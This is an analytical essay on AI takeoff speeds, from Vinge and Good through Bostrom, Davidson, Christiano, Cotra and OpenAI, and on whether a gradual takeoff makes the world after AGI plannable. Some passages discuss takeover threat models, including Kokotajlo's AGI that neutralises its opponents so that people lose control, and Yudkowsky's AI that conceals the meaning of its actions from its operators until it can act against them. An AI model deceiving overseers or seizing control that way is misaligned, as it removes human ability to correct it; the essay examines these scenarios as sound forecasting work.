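# Continuous AI takeoff and the case for planning the world after AGI

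## Vinge's prediction horizon and his distinction between soft and hard takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, or to the resulting transformation of the world.

People disagree about whether anyone can usefully plan for the world after AGI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that nobody could predict what would follow the creation of minds smarter than ours. Others have since replied, relying on Vinge's own distinction between soft and hard takeoff, that this depends on how the takeoff happens. If AI improves step by step over years, the world after AGI will grow out of the present one,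 and people can forecast and prepare for it much as they do for other large changes.

A future is thinkable if people can reason about it at all, forecastable if they can give useful probabilities for what it will contain, and plannable if actions they choose now can predictably improve it. Anyone can reason about the party politics of 2080, for example, but nobody can give useful odds on an election that year. Planning is also possible without a forecast, since a householder can make a home safer by fitting a smoke alarm with no idea whether or when there will be a fire.

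### Good's feedback argument

The idea that machines might far surpass people soon after matching them predates Vinge. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one in turn. Human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

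In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the same loop as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Many writers now call the loop recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits within two years, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2. If every round takes a year, perhaps because experiments and chip factories run no faster than before, the machines improve at a steady pace. The gain from each round might also shrink. All of these futures are compatible with Good's premises, but people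 living through them would find some much easier to predict than others.

### The wall across the future

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, first published his version in a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that human history would soon reach a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* reprints the passage under *Singularity*). Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he set out the argument in full. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. AI was one of four routes he described to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might also "wake up", the link between people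 and computers might become close enough to make the pair superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Good had given no figure for the speed of takeoff, and Vinge reasoned about it from evolution. Animals adapt, but seldom faster than natural selection, because each variation has to succeed or fail in the real world. People can try out actions in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. Superhuman minds would also make still more intelligent minds, on a shorter timescale each time. He expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, possibly even to the researchers responsible. He could offer only analogies for what would follow a month or two later, or a day or two later.

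Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to run into the consequences. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, so they have to extrapolate in detail. They could once put the truly strange developments millions of years ahead. Now their most diligent extrapolations put the unknowable in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to lie beyond that wall, and Vinge wrote that by 1993 even interplanetary ones did.

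The trouble that writers had in the 1980s is good evidence that the future after superintelligence would be hard to imagine in detail. A novelist needs particular characters who want particular things, and can't write a story about a superhuman mind without them. But much planning needs only coarser knowledge, such as whether there will be more energy or less, who will own the machines, and which laws will still bind anyone. The writers' trouble is weak evidence that these questions can't be answered.

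The comparison with animals matters more to Vinge's argument, and he used it to make two points, one about speed and one about understanding. In a 2008 interview that David Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge observed that even Stone Age people learned new ways to hunt far faster than natural selection could have shaped an animal to do the same. He also told Orban that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon.

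Some of these points could be true without the others, as a distinction in Vinge's 1993 essay shows. He called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it is of human quality but runs faster, perhaps a million times faster, and "strongly superhuman" if it is better in kind. Vinge asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of this would produce a single human insight. A world of weakly superhuman minds might change at a frightening pace, but a person with enough time could in principle follow what any of them was thinking. Only strongly superhuman minds would have thoughts that people could never understand. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and that considering the strong kind would lead to better guesses.

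John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, had already spoken of a "singularity" in human affairs, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress going ever faster. For Vinge, the essence was superhuman intelligence. In replies to critics in 1998, he explained that he had borrowed the word from general relativity, where it marks a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. Part of what he wanted to convey was a "wall" or "prediction horizon", a point in the future beyond which present knowledge is no guide. He did not think anything would become infinite, and he granted that the word's worst fault was to suggest it. A single step to a mind that people cannot follow would therefore be enough to create the wall, even if Good's loop never ran through endless rounds in a finite time.

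### Unknowable, or harder to understand

Vinge stated his prediction horizon most plainly in a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in its database of early predictions about the internet. He said things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken literally, that rules out thinking about the world after superintelligence, including forecasting it or planning for it.

Three years later, Vinge defended a weaker claim. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) had invited 34 people to comment on the idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and Vinge replied to the 13 who did. He began by reducing his position to two statements: superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He called this the mild form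 of his claim and thought it still very credible.

The mild claim is that someone today who tries to foresee a world with superintelligence will do worse than someone in 1830 who tried to foresee what railways would do to towns. The person in 1830 got a good deal wrong and some things right. Predictions about superintelligence may be far less accurate but still have some value. The important question is how much less accurate they will be, which the mild claim leaves open.

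Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument for the strong form. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge replied that he still intuitively disagreed, though for five or ten years he had been finding a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person, but it makes decisions based on an enormous amount of unconscious processing. The creature would seem a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. It is fairly easy to imagine because most human mental processing is also unconscious.

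Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, gathered from these exchanges that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but Vinge's later talks make that doubtful. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) told an audience at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, that events past the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this makes long-term thinking impractical in such a future, almost by definition. Three years later, Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that no one had learned more about the world after the singularity since 1993, because its leading players would have an intelligence beyond ours. He seems to have believed the strong claim throughout, while recognising that the mild one was easier to defend.

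### Three cases for planning

Even so, Vinge treated some routes to the singularity as more open to planning than others. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a short post in the 1998 mailing list discussion, Vinge (1998) divided the future "for planning purposes" into three cases: no singularity (or none that anyone would recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff.

Vinge then ranked some more specific scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. First was a very hard takeoff, which would leave people the least time to prepare. It would arise from "fine-grained" distributed systems, networks of very many small processors in everyday objects. Second was no singularity, and so no superintelligence, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Below these, he ranked intelligence amplification, in which tools make people themselves smarter, equal with "Metaman", the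 writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as a single organism. He associated Metaman with a gentle takeoff.

For that second case, Vinge offered in his replies a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so even exponential growth in computing would yield only linear progress. He did not claim that the law was true, but used it to work out what signs people should watch for before his prediction horizon. A long run of failures in large software projects would point towards a future without a singularity. If engineers turned instead to nondeterministic methods that resembled biology, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems were best described in animal terms, that would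 point towards a singularity.

The three cases call for different amounts of planning. Vinge told the Long Now audience that if the singularity never comes, plans that reach more than fifty years ahead could have great practical importance. He spoke more strongly about a soft takeoff when replying to Hanson, who had complained that the word "unknowable" was stopping clever people from thinking past a certain point and had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans for fun, and that if there is a soft takeoff, such speculation is "a matter of life and death". He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer".

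In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) told a computing conference in April that a hard takeoff would last a few days or a few hours. A soft takeoff would last years, and then "there might be time to plan" and to build good feeling with the new entities. Vinge (2005) gave a fuller account in September, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He again said that a soft takeoff would take years, and added that people may even disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Any warning would resemble that before an avalanche or an earthquake, and the event is "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves". It might follow from a random, innocent experiment, or come as the climax of a military arms race.

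Vinge's reasons for taking such a fast transition seriously were thin. In an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Gizmodo quoted in *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he relied on the rise of humans among the animals and on the speed of malicious software. His example was the Slammer worm, which he told Orban had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about 20 minutes. But a worm is a finished program that copies itself, so its speed doesn't show how fast people or machines can invent something new. Vinge claimed only that a hard takeoff was imaginable, and he told Orban that most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought it terribly unlikely.

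Vinge gave Orban two reasons why a slower transition would help, even if the minds at the end of it are just as far beyond ours. If the change takes years, what people do in those years affects how it turns out. People may also become smarter along the way, through better tools or medicine, in which case their present inability to understand superhuman minds could be "a moot point". He recalled hearing something similar in 1982 from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything he said except the name. Moravec thought the transition would be smooth and perfectly intelligible to those taking part, and he intended to be one of them. By 2010 Vinge had added a third reason, that people and their near-term enhancements will be there first, so they can keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them. He also called the run-up to the singularity a more tractable question than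 its aftermath.

Vinge's soft takeoff is long, and it passes through stages that people can see and respond to. A takeoff could have one of these properties without the other. Many writers now use "gradual takeoff" to mean both, while others have tried to define only one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, gave "slow takeoff" an exact definition in a 2018 post.

None of Vinge's reasons removes the prediction horizon. They concern what people can do, or become, before they reach it, and in 2010 he still held that nobody could describe what lies beyond it. The later argument for planning goes further. If each generation of AI is only somewhat better than the last, people at every stage may be able to foresee the next one clearly enough, and there may be no single point at which present knowledge stops being a guide. But a gradual takeoff might still leave the horizon in place,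 because each step could be clear to those who take it even if the whole path can't be seen from the start.

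## What "gradual" means: duration, jumps and what is measured

How gradual a takeoff looks depends on how long it lasts, how large its jumps are and what people measure. Some writers track AI's test scores, while others track economic output or progress in physical technology. The same events can look smooth on one measure and abrupt on another.

### Duration and jumps

People can measure how long a takeoff lasts once they agree on when it starts and ends. A takeoff is slow, in the plain sense, if it lasts years or longer.

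Jumps are harder to define because a jump is a departure from some expected path. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a survey of rival usages, borrows a test that the researcher Katja Grace proposed for technology in general. A discontinuity occurs when one advance raises a measure of progress well above what people would have expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years it would have taken to make the same gain at the past rate. If test scores have risen by 5 points a year and a new system adds 40 points at once, the jump equals eight years of progress. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as people would have predicted from past trends.

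Some readers objected that a curve can be mathematically continuous and still be almost vertical. A test based on extrapolating past progress also depends on which period people use. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so anyone who extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong, even though industrialisation took decades. Under a simpler definition, a takeoff is continuous if each system is only somewhat better than its predecessor, whatever the pace.

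A takeoff that is continuous but fast would not be gradual, nor would a slow one that contains a jump. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out in its textbook that a continuous takeoff can be fast. If a laboratory finished a new system every week, each 5% better than the last on some measure, no single step would be large, but after a year the systems would be more than twelve times better. A slow takeoff could contain a jump if one discovery turned a mediocre system into AGI overnight and shortages of chips and electricity then held back further progress for twenty years.

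Many people say "slow" when they mean "smooth". The post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that this misleads policymakers, because a smooth takeoff may take less calendar time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, the AI at each stage helps build the next, whereas in a sharp one hardly anyone applies AI seriously to AI research until near the end. This early help could plausibly make superintelligence arrive sooner, but it may also bring forward the start of the takeoff, so the time between start and finish needn't be shorter.

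The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish "capabilities takeoff speed", how quickly AI improves around human level, from "impact takeoff speed", how quickly its effect on the world grows. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two could differ. AI might improve rapidly inside laboratories while the economy adopts it slowly, so outsiders would see little of the progress. Or companies might adopt each modest improvement quickly, changing the economy a great deal without any leap in what AI can do.

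### Bostrom's and Davidson's intervals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured takeoff in clock time, from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it is strongly superintelligent, which he defined as having "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Vinge's soft takeoff, which takes years, would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

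Bostrom chose these ranges based on what people could do in the time available. Over decades, governments could react and engineers could test each more powerful system before building the next, but nobody could do either in a matter of hours. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out why he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He expected effort to rise steeply once a machine reached human level, first because the machine would attract investment and later because it would do most of the work of improving itself. He expected recalcitrance to fall or hold steady.

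Bostrom's measure of takeoff speed may be hard to apply because it starts when AI reaches human level, and there may be no single date when that happens. AI is likely to surpass people at some tasks long before others. The researcher Tobias Baumann, whose proposal Barnett includes in the survey, would avoid such thresholds and measure how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity rises.

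Tom Davidson tried to define the end points more precisely in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His interval runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. The 20% refers to tasks, though people often misreport it as jobs. Even a plumber's job includes cognitive tasks, such as interpreting what the plumber sees. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does those tasks.

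Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. 5% seemed too low, because one success such as automated driving might cross it. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the world.

Davidson estimated the length of the interval by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times more, or four factors of ten, though anything from one to eight factors seemed plausible. If people never used AI to speed up the work, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, and the interval would last eight years. In a fuller simulation, where AI takes over more and more of the research, it lasted about five. Davidson then ran the simulation many times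 with different assumptions, and the median was about three years.

In a tenth of the runs of Davidson's simulation, takeoff took 0.8 years or less. The simulation assumes that AI capability rises continuously with research effort, so these takeoffs were continuous but fast. Because of that assumption, the simulation can't be used to predict whether a jump will occur.

Davidson's interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson thought the more important question was how long AI would take to go from mattering enormously, while still falling short of people, to matching them. Davidson guessed that the further step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. Specialists sometimes confuse these intervals. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models for most of the drafting, at one point describe Davidson's model as estimating the time from human-level AI to substantially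 superhuman systems.

Recent forecasters have added other starting points. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), takeoff begins when AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the dates of milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. A forecast of "a three-year takeoff" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies which milestones mark its start and end.

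### Christiano's doublings

Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow takeoff is based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces, so it needs no date for AGI. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He adds that there should likewise be an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He expects this because he thinks weaker AI will speed up growth before the most powerful AI exists.

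The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise almost any path would count as gradual, because an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years ending at the same time.

Suppose that output doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one:

| Length of doubling | Growth per year | Year in which it ends | Output (start = 1) |
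|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | about 9% | 8 | 2 |
| 4 years | about 19% | 12 | 4 |
| 2 years | about 41% | 14 | 8 |
| 1 year | 100% | 15 | 16 |

This economy grows sixteenfold in 15 years, whereas one that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. It also passes Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling ends in year 12, two years before the one-year doubling starts.

If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, output would reach 32 times its starting level six months later and 64 times three months after that. All the remaining doublings would fit before the end of year 16, because 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... adds up to 16. These points all lie on a smooth curve, in which output after *t* years is 16/(16 − *t*), and the curve becomes vertical as *t* approaches 16. Real output can't become infinite, so something such as a shortage of energy or materials would have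 to slow growth first. The formula shows only that this simple description of growth must fail by year 16, and Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" for that sort of failure. A takeoff can therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and contain no jump, but still end in explosive growth.

The definition also allows jumps. An economy that grew by 19% a year for four years and then switched overnight to 100% a year would still meet it.

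*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, compares the definition with the historical record. The group looked for any time when world output had doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many, and found two apparent cases. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled after never having doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The other probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The industrial revolution counts as slow under the definition.

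A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would thus have almost no precedent. But both exceptions come from prehistory, when estimates of world output are little better than guesses, so the record is weak evidence of how often such breaks occur.

Barnett also describes a possibility he calls "no takeoff", in which world output never doubles in a single year. This could happen even if people build superintelligent computers, as long as those computers don't speed up the economy very much.

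### When output and capability come apart

Economic output may be a poor guide to AI progress, even if AI eventually transforms the economy. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that if AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, its contribution will hardly be visible in total output until shortly before it dominates.

A reply beneath the post, evidently by Christiano, works through an example. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because a total of 1 + 1 then becomes 1 + 3. Over the previous four years, AI output has risen from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, so the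 takeoff only just counts as slow.

Now suppose that AI output grows fivefold each year. The first year in which total output doubles begins when AI produces only about a third as much as people. Even if human output has been growing by 3% a year, total output has risen by only about half over the previous four years. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, although AI output has grown at a constant rate.

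The reply lists reasons to expect a slower takeoff than in this simple model. People and AI may be more productive together than apart, in which case early AI would raise output sooner. Progress also needs new computers and large experiments, which extra AI workers can't supply immediately. However, most AI systems might work on AI research, which employs very few people. AI could then speed up its own progress once it matched the output of millions of workers, long before it matched that of billions.

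Christiano once put the chance of a fast takeoff, in his own sense, at 30%. In the reply he raised it to 40–50%, with nearly all of that on paths close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also thought it fairly likely that whether takeoff counted as fast would depend on how people value AI research relative to other mental work. Someone who valued it highly might see output double over four years, while someone else saw very little change.

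In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to economic measures altogether. He thinks the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which could come years before or after growth accelerates. In one of his scenarios, companies take several years to put new AI to wide use. Weaker systems make large profits, and everyone is alarmed about AI well before the dangerous systems arrive. But by the time the economy has absorbed the earlier inventions, far more powerful ones are ready, and annual growth goes from 3% to 300% with no sustained period at 30%.

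In his contrasting scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and quickly builds a human-level AGI. The AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, too much to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and people soon lose control. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense even though people had almost no time to react.

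Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. He grants that the analogy is loose, and it shows only that power can shift a long way before growth speeds up. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not persuaded. Christiano expected companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so that each generation could raise growth before a much better one replaced it. They therefore disagree largely about how long it takes to put a new AI system to use.

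Kokotajlo would judge how slow a takeoff is by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning of larger ones, whether many projects share the lead, and how widely people recognise the danger. These conditions directly affect what people could do, but nobody can measure them with a single number.

### Progress in the physical world

Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, offers a measure that lies between what AI can do and what the economy produces. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), she starts from the average pace of discovery and improvement over roughly the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields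 would then make in each calendar year. A value of 1 would mean the pace had not changed, while a value of 50 would mean a century of progress in two years.

In the view usually called fast takeoff, AI that fully automates AI research leads within months to vastly superhuman AI. Physical technology barely improves at first, then makes centuries of progress within months, weeks or even days. Cotra notes that a graph of AI's mental abilities over the same period would rise rapidly but smoothly. The same takeoff would therefore be continuous when measured by AI's abilities and abrupt when measured by physical technology. Cotra prefers the physical measure because it better reflects what people outside the AI companies would experience.

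On the slow view, AI still speeds up its own improvement, but only after it has also automated the physical work of making chips and the other things AI depends on. People would see the physical world change before AI had fully automated science. Even so, the world would become unrecognisable within a few years of that point.

Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but worry little about it think automating science will speed up research modestly, or merely keep it from slowing down. That would amount to expecting a very slow takeoff in the physical world, or none. A decade ago, she writes, people argued about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even some who doubt that AI threatens human survival expect AGI within five or ten years, or think it has already arrived. She thinks much of the disagreement has moved from when AGI will arrive to what happens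 afterward. A six-month lead could give a country overwhelming military power if AGI brings centuries of progress in a few months, but would hardly matter if AGI just keeps rich economies growing at 2% a year for a little longer.

Cotra doesn't support this conjecture about what other people think with a survey. But Sarma and colleagues describe a similar group, the "economic skeptics", who may expect AGI soon but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later, because of regulation, robotics and the time organisations take to change.

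Some of the apparent disagreement may also be about words. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something milder by it than others do. They count takeoff from an earlier point, so their takeoff is longer even if they expect the same events as everyone else.

A slow takeoff in the physical world would not guarantee a slow one elsewhere. AI could improve rapidly inside laboratories and gain great influence over politics or finance before factories changed much.

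## The argument from a gradual takeoff to a future that can be planned

No writer has set out the whole argument that a gradual takeoff would let people plan for the world after AGI. The version below is a reconstruction from several authors, chiefly Christiano and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Most of them accept only some of the premises.

1. AI capability rises without large jumps, so each system is only somewhat better than the one before.
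2. Weaker systems change the world before stronger ones arrive.
3. Each stage resembles the last closely enough for knowledge of one to guide expectations of the next.
4. Institutions such as states, firms, property and law persist through the stages or adapt to them.
5. People have time to notice errors and correct them.

Therefore, the world after AGI is thinkable, forecastable and plannable.

Premise 1 describes a continuous takeoff, which could still be very fast. The argument assumes a slow takeoff only in premise 5, and the other four premises don't guarantee one.

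### What each conclusion needs

| Premise | Thinkable | Forecastable | Plannable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No large jumps | Not needed | Helpful | Helpful |
| 2. Weaker systems change the world first | Not needed | Helpful | Helpful |
| 3. Each stage resembles the last | Not needed | Needed for the whole path | Needed for the next stage |
| 4. Institutions persist or adapt | Not needed | Needed for social questions | Needed for most plans |
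| 5. Time to correct errors | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for most plans |

People can think about a future if only a few of their concepts, such as energy, ownership or conflict, still apply to it. Bostrom wrote about takeoffs that last minutes to days, and Vinge speculated about superhuman minds although he doubted that anyone could predict what they would do.

Forecasting depends mostly on premise 3, which could mean either that people at each stage can foresee the next one or that someone today can foresee the whole path. Photographs of a person taken on consecutive days look almost identical, but nobody could draw the face at eighty from a picture taken at two. Anyone in 2026 who forecasts the world after AGI has to assume that small differences between stages won't add up to large ones, and a resemblance between neighbouring stages doesn't ensure that.

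Even neighbouring stages may differ more than their capabilities suggest, because a small gain in ability can change behaviour completely. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would expect them to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious. A slightly later system that could hide everything would act against their wishes. The operators would have learned from the earlier system to expect good behaviour from the later one. The example assumes that the AI already wants something its operators would forbid. If it does, premise 1 can be true while premise 3 fails.

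Premise 4 matters for questions such as who will own the machines and which laws will bind them. Present law is a guide to future law if institutions persist, but the premise also allows them to adapt, in which case somebody may still be in charge under rules that nobody today would recognise. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argued in a personal capacity that human institutions should keep their leading role in world affairs, even if they evolve in ways that "may seem alien to us today" (*Introducing Intelligence Age*, 2026). Such institutions would satisfy premise 4, but a forecaster in 2026 would have very little basis for predicting their rules.

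Planning needs less foresight because people can revise a plan at each stage, so they need to see only one stage ahead. But they must have time to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and put it into effect before the next stage begins. Suppose a company needs six months of public use to find and repair a model's faults. If it releases a new generation every year, it can apply the lessons of each to the next. If it releases one every two months, two more generations will be in use and a third ready for release before it has finished repairing the first. A few plans, such as fitting a smoke alarm, work without revision.

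### Christiano on policy and preparation

In his 2018 post, Christiano asserted the first two premises. He reasoned that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an effect as a better one. The worse version should therefore arrive first and transform the world first. He thought this pattern had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He then made the claim testable by stating it in terms of doublings of world output.

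Christiano also wrote that in a slow takeoff, it would become obvious that AI was going to transform the world well before AI could kill everyone. Researchers would have time to experiment with different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond to it. But all this would happen within only a few years, in a world that was changing very quickly, and he warned that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

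He wrote that his main disagreement with people who expect a fast takeoff was about the period before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. They pictured AGI arriving in a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage, while he pictured a world already in upheaval, where everyone was probably alarmed. He did not forecast what the world would be like after superintelligence.

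That upheaval helps planning by alerting people that something large is under way, and it may expose problems in weaker systems while companies can still fix them. But the post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that if AI changes the world a great deal before it becomes superhuman, it will be harder to predict today what conditions later researchers will face. Any present work on institutions or public policy "might be irrelevant by the time it matters". Premise 2 therefore counts to some extent against premise 4 and against any detailed plan written now and left unrevised. A sudden takeoff next year would at least begin with governments and companies that people already know.

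Yudkowsky doubted that the warning would do much good. In his debate with Christiano, he compared it to the Covid pandemic, which had come in fairly predictable waves. By September 2021, rich countries had most of the vaccine they needed, and he complained that they weren't rushing to build more factories and that the American drug regulator was still moving slowly. He granted that the world was in some sense alarmed, but said that politicians had their own ways of reacting and weren't even discussing the measures he thought most useful. A single pandemic can't show how governments would respond to AI, but it is a reminder that having time to respond doesn't guarantee a useful response, and premise 5 requires both.

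Other writers accept different parts of the argument. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports premise 1 with reservations. It finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are extremely rare, but treats the matter as an open question. The philosopher Max More, who in 1998 predicted a "surge" rather than the singularity Vinge predicted, put more weight on institutions. *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world, which would leave institutions plenty of time.

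### Altman's case for a gradual transition

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman came closer than Christiano to the last two premises. He wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. He added that it lets society and AI develop together, and lets people work out what they want while the stakes are relatively low. OpenAI planned to release less powerful systems first and learn from them, to avoid situations where people have only "one shot to get it right".

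In much of this, Altman was recommending a gradual transition over a sudden one and arguing that his company should help bring it about. In the interview recorded in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he likewise said that the most responsible course was to release AI very gradually, so that institutions and policymakers could become familiar with it early, rather than to "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once".

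Gradual release isn't the same as gradual progress, however, because a company may make a large advance in private and let the public see it much later. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that made its researchers confident they could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so for more than a year people outside the company had no such system to learn from.

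Altman also wrote that institutions would have to be stronger and more experienced to make complex decisions about AGI. He considered it very difficult to plan without practical experience, because most expert predictions had been wrong so far. He thought AGI might speed up its own development, so even a transition that began slowly would probably move "pretty quickly in the final stages". If so, people would have the least time to correct mistakes when the systems were strongest. He thought AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points.

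Critics replied that early releases use up the time they are meant to provide. The post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* explains their reasoning with a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that superintelligence would arrive in about 2043. That would give safety researchers twenty years to learn to control it. But a company that sells popular chatbots puts money into AI and advances the state of the art, which brings the date forward. The critics therefore argue that the chatbots "burn timeline" even if they do no harm themselves.

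The reply to the critics is that the length of the takeoff may matter more than when it starts. People could learn more from five years of steady, visible progress than from ten quiet years followed by a sudden leap. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this argument as OpenAI's view and reports that it turned out stronger than expected. The argument still depends on whether starting early makes the takeoff slower. If early releases only attract more money and researchers, the takeoff may both start earlier and go faster.

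### OpenAI's "continuous world"

The fullest statement of the argument by an AI company is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). OpenAI used to think of AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Altman had described AGI in much the same way in 2023.

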